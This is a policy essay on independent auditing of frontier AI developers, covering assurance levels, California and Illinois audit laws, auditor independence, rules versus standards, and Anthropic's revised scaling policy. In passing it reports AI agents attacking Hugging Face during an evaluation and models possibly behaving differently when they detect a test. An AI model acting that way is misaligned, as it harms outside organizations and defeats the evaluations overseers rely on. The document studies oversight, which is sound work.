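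Accountants also offer conclusions of different strengths. When they give reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, they state that the company complied in all material respects. When they give limited assurance, they do less work and state only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that it didn't.

Suppose a biological filter was down on nine days of the year, and an auditor checks the logs for randomly chosen days. If she checks ten days, she has about a 78% chance of missing every outage, and could then honestly write that nothing had come to her attention. If she checks 100 days, the chance falls to about 5%. However many days she checks, she still has to decide whether any outage she finds is material.

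Homewood and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). An outside reviewer would assess whether a developer is complying with its own framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but the reviews would also cost money and could damage the company's reputation or expose sensitive information. The reviewer doesn't have to judge how much risk is acceptable, which makes agreement easier, but a developer could pass with a poor framework.

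### Four levels of assurance

An audit can involve a week of reading documents or a year of testing inside the company, and a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell which. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given the access and checks it was based on.

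At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells her, and her conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system's properties. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and count METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report among the earliest examples. That review fits the description well because METR relied on Anthropic to confirm its assumptions.

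At AAL-2, the auditor needs more access to non-public information than at AAL-1, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and AAL-1 as the baseline for the rest. At AAL-3 the auditor takes even less on trust, and at AAL-4 she can rule out material deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

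Auditors need more access at higher levels. This may include the model's internals, details of its training, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. To limit leaks, a company could show its most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team on its own premises.

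#### How much disagreement each level removes

Anthropic did not run its biological filters on 133 million contractor conversations. An AAL-1 auditor who accepted the company's account of where the filters ran would have missed this gap. An AAL-2 auditor might have found it by checking the logs against other records, and an AAL-4 auditor would also have been able to say whether anyone had hidden it. Each higher level leaves auditors less room to disagree about whether the safeguard exists and operates, because they can check more for themselves instead of trusting the company.

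Two auditors who both know that 50,000 contractors had unfiltered access can still disagree about whether the filter is adequate, because they may differ on how likely it was that one of the contractors meant harm. Better access lets auditors make better-informed guesses. It may also reduce disagreement that comes from differing trust in the company, since an auditor who suspects it of hiding bad results will interpret the same tests more harshly than one who doesn't. But even an AAL-4 auditor cannot learn from the company's records how inventive future attackers will be or how much risk the public should accept.

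Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, confirming that a specific claim is true (typically something like a training compute figure), from evaluation, measuring or analysing a system or company. They want auditors to do both, and to evaluate a developer's practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. Verification mostly concerns whether a practice exists and is in operation, so competent auditors with enough access should usually agree. Evaluation against best practice comes closer to judging whether a practice is adequate, but only in the sense of being as good as other developers' practices.

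They also want auditors to follow a standardised process but define their own metrics and criteria, instead of merely confirming the company's. These aims are in tension. Letting auditors choose the criteria is sensible because a company will tend to choose tests it can pass, but two auditors may then measure different things, which accountants' rules on criteria are meant to prevent. Publishing the auditor's criteria before the audit would help somewhat, though it would also let the company prepare for them.

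Audits of AI also go out of date unusually fast. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A filter audited in January would then need to be re-examined if the developer replaced the underlying model in February, even if the next annual audit was not yet due.

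The proposal's many authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate AI models and would presumably get some of the extra work. These people also know the most about the job, so this isn't a reason to dismiss the proposal, but others should probably decide how much auditing is worth paying for.

### What is law and what is not

Much of what politicians and companies have announced about auditing frontier developers isn't binding.

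| Measure | Status | What it does | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year | From 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law | The state designates expert auditors, but nobody has to use them | Criteria due by 1 January 2028; the governor ordered them by 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Auditors must register and follow independence rules | Registry due by 1 January 2029; the governor ordered it by 1 December 2027. Ban on unregistered audits from 1 January 2029 |
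| Executive order N-9-26 | Order to state agencies | Brings forward the two deadlines above and commissions expert advice | 18 September 2026 |
| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendations to California | State safety standards, compulsory outside verification, licensed auditors | 18 November 2026 |
| US House bill | Proposal | Compulsory security audits by auditors with federal accreditation | July 2026 |
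| Embedded evaluators | Company pledges | Outside evaluators work inside the developer | From September 2026 |

#### Illinois

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) identifies Illinois's SB 315 as the first US law to require third-party safety auditors. Starting in 2028, auditors will determine each year whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its framework duties. This is close to a mandatory version of the compliance reviews Homewood and colleagues proposed.

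The arrangement is odd by accountants' standards because the developer chooses and pays the auditor and also writes most of the criteria. Where those criteria are vague, the auditor has to decide what they mean.

#### California's two laws

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the agency to consider whether an applicant has the expertise to assess a model's risks, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the state approves the auditor without specifying how good a safeguard must be. Two designated organizations could apply different tests to the same safeguard, and a developer could hire the one whose test it expected to pass.

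The agency must convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards, which could eventually narrow the differences. An earlier draft went further and, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had a state commission develop standards for how auditors assess AI models.

The law doesn't require developers to hire any of these organizations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework "voluntary". When Newsom signed it together with AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said California couldn't expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But these two laws still let the industry decide whether anyone else evaluates it.

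A developer's main incentive to volunteer for an audit is a clause about lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit "has been performed" to an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive. Read literally, the clause covers whether an audit took place, not its result, so even a developer that did badly could cite the audit, although the plaintiff would then surely cite the findings. A law-firm account on Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

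An early version of the bill offered developers a much stronger incentive. Private bodies would have certified models, and a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This would have persuaded more developers to take part, but it would also have given them a very strong reason to choose a lenient certifier. The weaker incentive may therefore be better until somebody can tell lenient certifiers from strict ones.

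AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits an AI system's internal controls for compliance with state law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must register with the state, avoid interests that could reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity, and sign and date a statement that she followed the law. Her report must cover the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and she must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq. If she breaks the rules, the state can remove her from the registry and refer her to the attorney general.

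#### The governor's order and the November report

Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) moved the agencies' deadlines forward but gave developers no new duties. It also asked for expert advice on stronger laws, including whether an independent verification organization should verify every large developer's safety framework and risk assessments "pursuant to standards determined to be adequate" by such an organization. Under that arrangement, the same kind of private body would decide both what counts as adequate and whether the developer had achieved it.

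The agency's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, took a different approach. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), its main recommendation is that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Four outside experts advised on the report, including Stanford professor Rob Reich and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

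This addresses the gap in all the American state laws by giving auditors something other than the developer's own framework to judge against. But a baseline could be as precise as a numerical limit or as vague as another rule that relies on the word "appropriate". If the standards are vague, auditors will disagree about them as they would about a vague framework, though every company would at least be judged against the same wording.

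CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists two further recommendations about auditors. The first is that California license them, with the power to revoke the licence of any that lacks independence or expertise. The second is that the state "consider" having officials assign auditors to developers. State legislators, who return on 7 December, would have to pass a bill to make either recommendation law.

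#### Carnegie's advice on SB 53

The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote set out how California should implement SB 53, eight days before the state published its recommendations. The report recommends that government bodies verify companies' claims, including those about how well their practices work. It also recommends that California strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and decide early how detailed a safety framework must be.

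It makes sense to settle the level of detail first, because an auditor can verify a detailed claim much more easily than a general one. But verifying that a practice works takes far more work than verifying that it exists. For now, the state has only the investigations the attorney general can manage and whatever verification developers choose to buy.

### Who pays, who chooses and who opens the door

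SB 813 lets an auditor accept payment at market rates from the company she assesses, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying her more for a favorable assessment, but she may still fear being replaced after an unfavorable one. If the developer pays $2 million a year and would normally keep the same auditor for ten years, an unfavorable assessment in the first year wouldn't affect that year's fee but could lose her $18 million in later fees.

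This arrangement suits the frontier AI industry badly because there are so few developers to audit. An auditor whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. The international ethics code for accountants considers a firm's independence threatened when one listed client provides more than 15% of its fees for two years running. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals that brought down Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

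Developers also have leverage over auditors because they control access. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. Bauer-Kahan said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that she had heard the same from evaluators who feared a company might not let them back in. She asked what they were avoiding saying as a result. Even a nonprofit that took no fees could feel this pressure, because it would still need access to do its work.

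Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the danger to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for a good rating. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators out of a common pool, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Pooling would stop a developer from withholding a fee from a critic, but the developer could still choose a gentler evaluator next year or refuse access.

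State assignment would stop developers from choosing their evaluators, as it did for factories in the Gujarat experiment, but those factories didn't control the payment either. California's report recommends only that the state consider assignment. It also proposes funding public computing through a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, which suggests that developers would keep paying them. Assignment alone might be enough, since a company that can't pick its auditor has less to offer her.

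A state with only three or four qualified organizations to assign would also keep sending the same people back to the same developers. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for developers to let in several evaluation groups, each with full editorial control and as much access as the company's own safety staff. This could partly solve the problem. If two groups examined the same safeguard, outsiders could compare their verdicts, and a group that softened its report would risk embarrassment when the other group's report appeared. But each additional group could also leak information, so developers will probably resist the idea for their most sensitive systems.

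Auditors may also hope to work for the companies they audit. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim compares outside experts' recent moves into AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and industry. Anthropic pays an entry-level research economist nearly three times what a typical American professor in the relevant fields earns. Of the people behind the Carnegie report, Tino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen went to the state office that receives developers' reports under SB 53. Their moves show how small the pool of experts is, though they don't discredit the report.

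Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. AB 1405 mostly covers moves from developer to auditor. An audit firm can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit. An early draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after finishing, but the enacted version only stops them from seeking or accepting one while they take part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply for a job at the company days after giving it a favourable report.

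### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that President Trump and most of the largest American technology companies supported the idea. Nobody had said who would pay the evaluators, what they would be allowed to see or whom they would report to.

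Unlike an evaluator who visits once a year, an embedded one might notice that a filter is off in the week it happens. She can also follow a model through training, which is when OpenAI's agents have caused much of the trouble. But she gets to know the people she evaluates. Short and colleagues found that factory auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before, and an evaluator who sees the training team every day is presumably at greater risk of underreporting. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, but each new one would need months to learn how the company works.

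An auditor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In the weeks after the pledges, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the employees shared. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and if that is true, an interview with one of them would be less informative than it appears. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the attorney general, but its list of people they may tell does not include private evaluators.

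The pledges are also voluntary, and the companies can define their terms. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be setting the terms of their own safety protocols (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). In his order, Newsom asked whether California should require developers to host embedded organizations designated by the state. Such a requirement would at least let someone other than the developer decide what evaluators may see and when they may publish.

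However, a legal requirement might make the audits more superficial. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements would prevent companies from testing for show. They may both be right about different companies. A legal requirement could make an enthusiastic developer less cooperative, but without one, a reluctant developer, which is probably more dangerous, would not be audited at all.

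### Should governments do the auditing themselves?

A government auditor doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill for her work, and a legislature can give her a right of entry. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want private organizations to do most of the auditing, under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new models. They also worry about concentrating power over AI in a single institution. In their scheme, as in financial auditing, the government would set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit them and punish negligent or misleading work. The bill that six members of the House of Representatives proposed in July would likewise have the Commerce Department accredit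 private auditors, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Google has also called for audits that the government oversees.

The argument about staff seems right for now, but it partly depends on pay. If governments can't compete with AI companies for a few dozen specialists, small nonprofits will have trouble too. A surcharge on developers could pay for specialists at either.

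The argument about power is stronger than it may look. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and approved access customer by customer. Hashim welcomed the government's action but noted that it had no defined standards for what makes a model safe to release. Officials were deciding what was adequate without published criteria, a signed opinion or a second assessor. They may have decided correctly, but a developer out of favour with the president would have had no way to show that a decision was wrong, and neither would the public if a favoured developer got approval too easily.

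Whether auditors are public or private probably matters less than whether they follow published criteria and whether the developer can get rid of them. A private auditor whom the state licenses and assigns is in some ways more independent of the developer than a government official who hopes to get a job there.

### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Its staff inspect the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They pick some of a firm's audits, often the riskier ones, and read the working papers to check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support the audit opinion. The board publishes the faults it finds in particular audits, but keeps criticism of a firm's general quality control private if the firm fixes the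 problem within a year.

The PCAOB found that auditors had insufficient evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits its staff reviewed in 2023. This rate doesn't measure how many American companies publish false accounts, because inspectors deliberately choose difficult cases and an auditor can reach the right conclusion on too little evidence, as METR thought Anthropic had done about automated research. Still, the rate is high for a mature profession with detailed standards, and nobody outside the firms would know about it if inspectors hadn't read the files.

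Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. California already has parts of this. SB 813 requires procedures for suspending or terminating a designation on grounds such as misleading audit reports, poor documentation and conflicts of interest, and an inspector could review the ten years of records under AB 1405. Neither law requires anyone to recheck a sample of finished audits, so the state may learn about bad work mainly from complaints.

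An inspector could repeat some of an AI auditor's checks exactly, such as confirming from the original logs that a filter ran on the days the auditor listed. If the auditor concluded that the filter was adequate, the inspector could check that the auditor tried hard enough to break it and answered the obvious objections. She would then be judging whether the evidence was "sufficient", which, like "adequate", is an open standard that inspectors might apply differently. The PCAOB has a firmer basis for this judgment because accountants have thousands of past audits to compare.

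The PCAOB can look at only a fraction of the audits of American listed companies. But if a dozen frontier developers each had one major audit a year, a small team could read every file, and the developers and auditors would know to expect this.

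## Which safety requirements can be turned into fixed rules?

Auditors will almost never disagree about whether a developer published its safety framework, but they may well disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate. A legislature could try to prevent this by replacing words like "adequate" with fixed rules. Fixed rules work well for requirements about documents and deadlines, and less well for those about tests and security. Nobody yet knows what rule to write for safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour.

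### What rules cost

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ mainly in when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or official decides what an open standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it is more worthwhile when the same situation comes up often.

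In an invented example, a good rule for testing biological filters costs $5 million to write and $10,000 to apply to one developer. An open standard costs $500,000 to write but $200,000 to apply, because experts have to argue about every case. If officials assess 12 developers a year for ten years, the rule costs $6.2 million in total and the standard $24.5 million. But if technology changes so fast that officials have to rewrite the rule every year, it costs $51.2 million. Frontier AI has few developers and fast-changing technology, and both make rules less cost-effective compared with standards.

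Rules also tend to cover too much or too little, a problem Cass Sunstein discussed in *Problems with Rules* (1995). A speed limit slows a careful driver on an empty road and lets a reckless one drive at the limit in fog. Companies can also game rules. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them. An AI model might likewise behave differently when it detects a test, without anyone at the company intending it, and METR thought Anthropic had been too confident in dismissing that possibility.

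Open standards have their own problems. Julia Black, who studied British financial regulation, described several in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008). Firms that don't know how an official will read a standard may act cautiously and copy each other, which wastes the standard's flexibility. Firms won't take a standard seriously unless the regulator enforces it, but too much enforcement makes them demand detailed rules. Open standards also work best when the regulator and the firms already trust each other. California and OpenAI presumably don't, since they are now in court.

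### Starting with principles

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this literature to frontier AI. They call open standards "principles" and describe a spectrum from principles to rules, on which each requirement has its own place. A statute can stay general while a regulator adds detail, and a technical body such as the International Organization for Standardization can add more.

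They use four questions to decide how specific a requirement should be at most:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- How closely do the companies' interests match the purpose of the law?

Specific rules make most sense when people understand the risk, know how to reduce it and need certainty. If companies' interests diverge from the public's, the law needs either specific rules or close oversight of how companies interpret broad principles.

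Someone must also decide who should supply the detail. Schuett and colleagues look for people who have the relevant knowledge, can update a requirement quickly, have interests that match the law's purpose, and can be supervised by a higher authority. These conditions can conflict. A standards body full of industry engineers may know the most, but a regulator should hesitate to give it a job that the regulator can't take back.

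Schuett and colleagues then sort nine practices that the British government listed in 2023. They think rules can already specify what information developers must report, because governments know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. Rules for labeling AI-generated material and for reporting ordinary software flaws can also be fairly specific. They place security in the middle. They would keep requirements general for now for capability thresholds, dangerous-capability tests, misuse monitoring, training-data checks and safety research. For tests, the best way to draw out a model's abilities varies by model, and the developer's own staff usually know it best.

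They recommend that legislators require developers to follow general principles, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level, and that regulators and independent third parties closely oversee how developers do so. They also recommend that governments urgently build up regulators' expertise. As good practices emerge, they think the principles should probably give way to rules.

American nuclear regulation went the other way, starting with detailed rules and moving towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and had come to seem too burdensome. But AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry, whereas nuclear regulators started out knowing more because the military had developed the technology.

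### Which assumptions still hold?

The recommendation rests on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast.
- Many safety practices are immature.
- Developers are best placed to improve them.
- Developers' interests differ from the public's.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators are still better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
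- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be preferable if some of these are wrong.

Most of them still look right in late 2026. The risks are still changing. In February, Anthropic added sabotage by its own models to the risks its policy covers and removed radiological and nuclear risks. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which California's reporting rules barely provided for. The companies can still cope with uncertainty, since the heavier state duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

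The assumptions that safety practices are immature and that regulators know little about them are truer in some areas than in others. Filters against biological misuse have improved, but testing may have become harder, since METR couldn't get a robust time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. National institutes in Britain and the United States now have experience testing frontier models, but the states that passed the laws have much less.

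The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge practices more easily than they can write rules. Schuett and colleagues say judging practices is "significantly easier", but their support is mostly that regulators have or will soon have some of the expertise and can consult outsiders. The assumption is plausible for obvious failures, since an inspector can notice that a filter is switched off without being able to build one. But to judge whether a working filter would stop a determined attacker, the inspector needs to know how hard to attack it and how many successful attacks are too many, which is enough to write most of the rule.

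The American states also followed only part of the recommendation. They left the safeguards general, but no state official has a clear duty to judge whether those safeguards are good enough, and California created no inspectorate. The argument for principles depends on close oversight, so it doesn't justify the state laws as they stand.

### Six requirements, from easy to hard

| Requirement | Can it be a fixed rule now? | Reason |
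|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Anyone can check whether the document exists and when it changed |
| Report an incident by a deadline | Mostly | Dates are easy to compare, but lawmakers must define an incident |
| Run a named test | Yes, for a while | An official can check the records, but a better test may soon appear |
| Secure model weights | Partly | A rule can list known controls, but someone must decide which attackers to plan for |
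| Test "sufficiently" | Only a minimum | Testers can't tell when they have found a model's limits |
| Have "adequate" misalignment safeguards | Not yet | Experts have no agreed set of safeguards and no reliable measure of whether they work |

Even the easier requirements involve some judgement. California normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An official can count the hours, but the developer must first decide whether the risk is "imminent" to know which deadline applies.

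A rule that names a test should also specify how much effort testers should make, because a model can do much better with 24 hours and feedback than with two hours and no feedback. The rule should also specify which models it covers. xAI's numerical limit on lying apparently didn't make this clear enough. Rules also need regular updates. Miles Brundage, lead author of the proposal for four assurance levels, suggested updating the EU's Code of Practice every quarter and letting companies follow the previous version for three more months. His *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also recommends a presumption in favour of simplifying the Code, because such documents tend to grow.

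That draft also shows why security is only partly suited to rules. Under it, companies that expected attacks from states were to prepare for a demanding level of protection. Brundage asked what a company should base that expectation on. He roughly suggested comparing attackers' budgets with the value of what they might steal, so that a model costing a billion dollars to train would eventually need the highest level. An official could apply a cost threshold fairly easily, but it would require less protection for cheap models, which can also be dangerous.

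The same draft proposed a numerical target for sufficient testing. For the highest risk tiers, the engineering hours that a company spent drawing out a model's abilities had to average 75% of the hours spent on its largest non-safety project. If that project had 200 engineers building the next model, the company would need another 150 on testing. Brundage thought companies would have to nearly double their engineering staff or drastically cut other work, and he recommended scrapping the target. Companies could also have evaded it easily. A company that split its 200-person project into four projects of 50 would need only about 38 engineers on testing.

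A minimum can still be useful. For example, a rule could require at least 20 days of testing by people outside the company, and an assessor could still find that a particular model needed more. But companies and officials may come to treat the minimum as sufficient.

Lawmakers don't have even a good minimum standard for misalignment safeguards, but they could settle some related questions, such as when safeguards are required. A rule that every model with high cyber capability needs them, whatever its autonomy, would have ended the argument about whether OpenAI needed them for GPT-5.3-Codex, though it wouldn't have shown whether OpenAI's safeguards were any good.

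### What fixed triggers did at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, used a fixed trigger. Once a model reached a given capability level, the company had to have certain safeguards ready, and it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces this commitment to the policy's first version, from September 2023. The commitment always had an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

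On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It kept its existing safeguards but made protection against theft by states a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports and published a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as "no hard commitments".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks that without the old triggers, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting past safeguards) involving chemical and biological weapons. That work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. He isn't sure the result was worth all the effort.

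The security trigger worked less well. Even Anthropic's own staff evidently didn't agree on what the written standard required. Some thought the required level, ASL-3, meant that even a sophisticated employee with authorised access shouldn't be able to steal a model's weights, while others thought it didn't cover such people. Karnofsky also worries that Anthropic may have neglected less exciting improvements by concentrating on the weights and on limiting how much data could leave its systems.

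The next level, protection against state-backed thieves, was much harder. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that within two years its models would have capabilities likely to require it. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so much that the effect would be similar. This was the background to the "enormous" pressure he described to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities.

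Anthropic had handled similar uncertainty differently when caution was less disruptive. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. It could act on its doubts because the safeguards were achievable. At the next level, the same doubts might have stopped the company's work for years. Staff still had to judge whether a model had crossed the line, and deciding that it had would have been extremely disruptive.

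#### Was the rule bad, or just lonely?

Critics put less blame on the policy's design. Gallagher argues that it failed because it applied only to Anthropic, while competitors were free to continue. She quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Others think Anthropic broke a promise. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, adds that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments he helped remove.

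Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally. But he says he always saw the first version as something to revise, and that rigid promises can push people to satisfy the wording of a safeguard rather than its purpose. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still see a loss, because a pause would have been a credible warning and they doubt that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would have the same effect.

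Both sides seem partly right. If every developer had to obey the same trigger, Anthropic would have less reason to fear falling behind. But a company with a finished model would still lose a lot of money by declaring it too dangerous to release, so its staff would still be under pressure. A legislature that wanted fixed triggers would therefore need someone other than the developer to decide when a model had reached one.

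#### A thinner document for the state

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. By her account, the framework is legally binding but vague, because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises were in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which wasn't legally binding.

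Gallagher belongs to a group that campaigns against weak safety policies, and a company lawyer would describe the arrangement more favorably. But SB 53's incentive to promise little gave Anthropic an obvious reason to adopt it. Anthropic could also drop the pause commitment without weakening anything in its compliance framework. An auditor using that framework would probably pass the company, as Gallagher points out, and would learn little about whether it had kept its more ambitious promises.

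### Between a rule and an open standard

Lawmakers can give companies and assessors more guidance without fixing every detail. One way is comply-or-explain, which Britain uses for the governance of listed companies. A company follows the provisions of a published code or explains why it departed from them. An AI regulator could name a biological test and let a developer use another if it published its reasons, so the rule wouldn't block a better test. But someone has to read the explanations and reject bad ones, or companies will copy them from each other.

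European law also uses a presumption of conformity. If a company follows an officially recognised technical standard, officials presume it has met the general legal requirement the standard covers. Under the AI Act, developers can rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance until such a standard is available, but following the Code doesn't create the presumption. Schuett and colleagues note that a regulator can keep control by reserving the power to decide which standards create the presumption. Without that power, an industry-dominated body could in effect decide what counts as adequate for every developer.

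A safe harbour protects a company that takes specified steps, while leaving others free to meet the general standard in their own way. Under American medical privacy law, for example, a hospital can treat patient records as anonymous if it removes 18 kinds of identifying detail, or if a qualified expert determines that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The first route is a fixed rule, and the second is an open standard. A hospital can't use the first route if it actually knows that the remaining information could identify a patient. A safe harbour for AI tests could have a similar exception, so that a developer couldn't rely on a passing score after learning of an attack that the test had missed.

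Officials can also publish decisions about what an open standard means in particular cases. The court in Wyndham cited an earlier FTC complaint that had warned companies about similar security failures. If California's attorney general had published a view on whether OpenAI's ambiguous framework required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, every developer would have learned how the state reads ambiguous promises. But such decisions would accumulate slowly because there are so few developers, and officials would have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

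### Who should write the detail?

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the argument for regulating companies rather than models, has defended SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules. Gallagher reports that he thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't want the companies to write their own either. She points to accounting, where a private nonprofit sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees it.

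Ball's argument is strong against writing a particular test into a statute. It is weaker against letting an expert body update the tests every few months, and it gives no reason not to check whether a developer's own choice was good enough.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose another way to divide the work. They say governments struggle to turn general aims into technical requirements, while industry bodies that can do so aren't accountable for the value judgments involved. In their scheme, governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can write rules, monitor compliance and penalize violations. The government audits the private regulators and makes them compete. California's SB 813 also has the state approve private organizations, but it doesn't oblige any developer to use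 one.

Competition between private regulators could produce better methods than a legislature would think of. A private regulator for banks, for example, might build software that continually samples transactions and checks their AI systems. The government could compare regulators by how much fraud got through. But developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on the government noticing leniency in the results.

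This is much harder when the outcome is a rare catastrophe. A lenient regulator and a strict one would probably both have clean records for years. The government could instead send its own testers to attack a sample of safeguards, but it would then have to decide how hard they should try and what failure rate to allow. Some of the outcomes Hadfield and Clark suggest are also open standards, such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents for autonomous vehicles. They acknowledge that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

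#### OpenAI's proposed amendments

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had supported only after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the changes would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as behaviour that could get past an outside organization's security and expose its confidential information.

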